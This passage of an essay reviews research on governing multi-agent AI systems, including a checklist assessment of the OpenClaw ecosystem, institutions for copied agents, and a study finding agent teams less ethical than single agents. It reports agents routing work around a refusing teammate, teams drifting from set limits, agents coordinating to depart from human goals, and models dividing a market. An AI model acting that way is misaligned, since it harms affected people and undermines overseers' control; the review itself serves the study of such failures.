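*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's general theory of society, in which every viable social system must obtain resources, set and pursue goals, hold its members together (integration) and preserve its values. Each function is divided into the same four, which makes sixteen subfunctions. Within integration, for instance, Ruan identifies the goal-pursuit part with enforcement and the integration part with courts.

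Ruan then splits each of the sixteen into four yes-or-no items and uses the 64 items to assess OpenClaw, an ecosystem of independently run agents with a shared registry of skills and a social network called Moltbook. On public evidence, at most 19 per cent of the items, or about 12, were present. Enforcement scored two out of four because it had some tools and working mechanisms but no coordination with other functions and no basis in shared values. Ruan found neither such coordination nor a basis in shared values in any of the sixteen.

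This assessment is Ruan's own coding of how far OpenClaw matches the scheme. A lack of courts is a defect only if agents need courts, which the scheme assumes. Ruan acknowledges that the mapping is a heuristic and "not a falsifiable empirical claim", but says that the case for all sixteen functions would be weakened if an ecosystem with fewer than eight of them kept cooperating and stayed aligned with human aims.

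Ruan also accepts that Parsons's theory assumes societies tend towards integration, whereas some agents will treat rules as obstacles to get round. Ruan replies that the scheme specifies what to build, and that other methods must make it robust against such agents. This reduces the scheme to a checklist, which may still be useful. Somebody working through its sixteen functions would notice that OpenClaw had no way of settling disputes. But OpenClaw's more obvious failures, such as the 1,184 malicious skills in one attack, were apparent without the checklist.

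### One copy, three institutions

Törnberg and Ruan both begin with human societies, but Gurney and Morstatter question that starting point. They argue that history contains many human institutions but only one sample of members' capacities, which is what matters for AI agents, because the members all had much the same ones. They propose describing institutions by features such as positions, rights, information and settlement, then looking for combinations that nobody has named.

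Their example is an agent whose skill at planning routes somebody copies exactly. An institution can treat the copy in at least three ways.

| The copy becomes | Who owns the copied skill? | Who owes the customer the task? | Who gets paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | The copy | The copy | The copy |
| Licensed capacity | The original provider | A temporary program with no account | The original provider |
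| A successor | The copy | The original and its successors jointly | Whichever of them does the task |

In a simulation, sixteen planners and sixteen copies competed under three arrangements for limited computing time to do 64 tasks for eight customers. The routes, checks and completion times were identical under all three, but the institutional facts differed. There were 24 economic participants under licensing and 40 under each of the other two.

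The differences would matter when something went wrong. Suppose a licensed copy fails to deliver a route. The temporary program that owed the task has no money and has already disappeared, so the customer needs a further rule that makes somebody else pay. Under the successor arrangement, another member of the family still owes the route. The simulation shows that all three arrangements are coherent enough to run, but it did not test failures because every task succeeded. Gurney and Morstatter state that it has no bearing on efficiency or incentives.

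Gurney and Morstatter looked for a complete human counterpart to the successor arrangement and did not find one, though their search was limited and the law on dividing companies is similar in some respects. Artificial agents may therefore need institutions that people have never had, but this is a conjecture. They acknowledge that a careful search might keep leading back to familiar institutions, which would suggest that those institutions do not depend on human limitations.

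### Better results and worse conduct

Even if borrowed rules make a group of agents more effective, they may not make it better aligned. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams whose members had different roles. Ten tasks were business problems based on US federal agencies' actions against companies. Two were programming jobs, one of which involved a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a cheaper policy risked missing more cases.

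On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the business proposals, "ethics" meant following the constitution, a published document that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. Single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher for ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7, than teams of the same model. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received the top score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found a gap.

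Transcripts suggest two reasons for this gap. Agents that worked on a narrow part of a problem lost sight of the wider limits. And when an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and sent their work to agents that would, so its refusal didn't hold up the team the way a nurse who refuses an order can hold up a hospital. Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model or task would show the gap.

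A designer who averaged the scores for results and conduct could miss a decline in conduct. If a team's results rose from 0.5 to 0.9 while its conduct fell from 0.9 to 0.5, its average would stay the same. Törnberg therefore separates *collective capability*, which is what a group of agents can accomplish, from *collective alignment*, which is whether the group stays within the goals and limits that people have set. The OpenAI agents increased their collective capability by coordinating, and used it to depart from those goals and limits.

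### What an experiment cannot settle

Any test of alignment needs a standard to compare conduct with. Shen and colleagues used Anthropic's document, and say they did not measure whether the agents were ethical in any broader sense. Their results can show that teams strayed from the document, but not that the document is right or that Anthropic was entitled to decide its contents. Basing the business problems on enforcement cases adds an outside judgement about harm, but the researchers note that such cases also reflect the agencies' jurisdiction, resources and politics.

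The auctions have the same limitation. Sunder points out that allocative efficiency measures the total gain but not how traders divide it. A market in which sellers took nearly all of the gain could therefore still score 99 per cent. Somebody has to decide whether that division is acceptable, because running the market again cannot settle the question.

Törnberg argues that experiments can assess whether agents keep to a goal but cannot determine whether the goal is legitimate. An experiment holds the goal fixed and varies the rules. It might find that agents sell more painkillers under one rule than under another, and that finding would hold whether or not they should be selling more. Evidence can still undermine a defence of a goal. If a hospital defends faster rounds by saying that patients want them, a survey might show that patients would rather sleep. But the survey would not settle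 how much weight to give patients' wishes against those of nurses or taxpayers.

Törnberg argues that people must keep authority over goals and acceptable risks, and that those who exercise it must answer to the people affected. He cites Kitcher's view that research priorities should come out of informed deliberation about what society needs. Ruan similarly places human values above the agents' rules and markets. Neither provides a procedure for cases where people want different things. In the simulated market where language models divided the products between them, the models had been told to maximise profit, as a firm's owners might well have told them to. In a real market this would count as human direction, but the customers paying the higher prices would have had no say in it.
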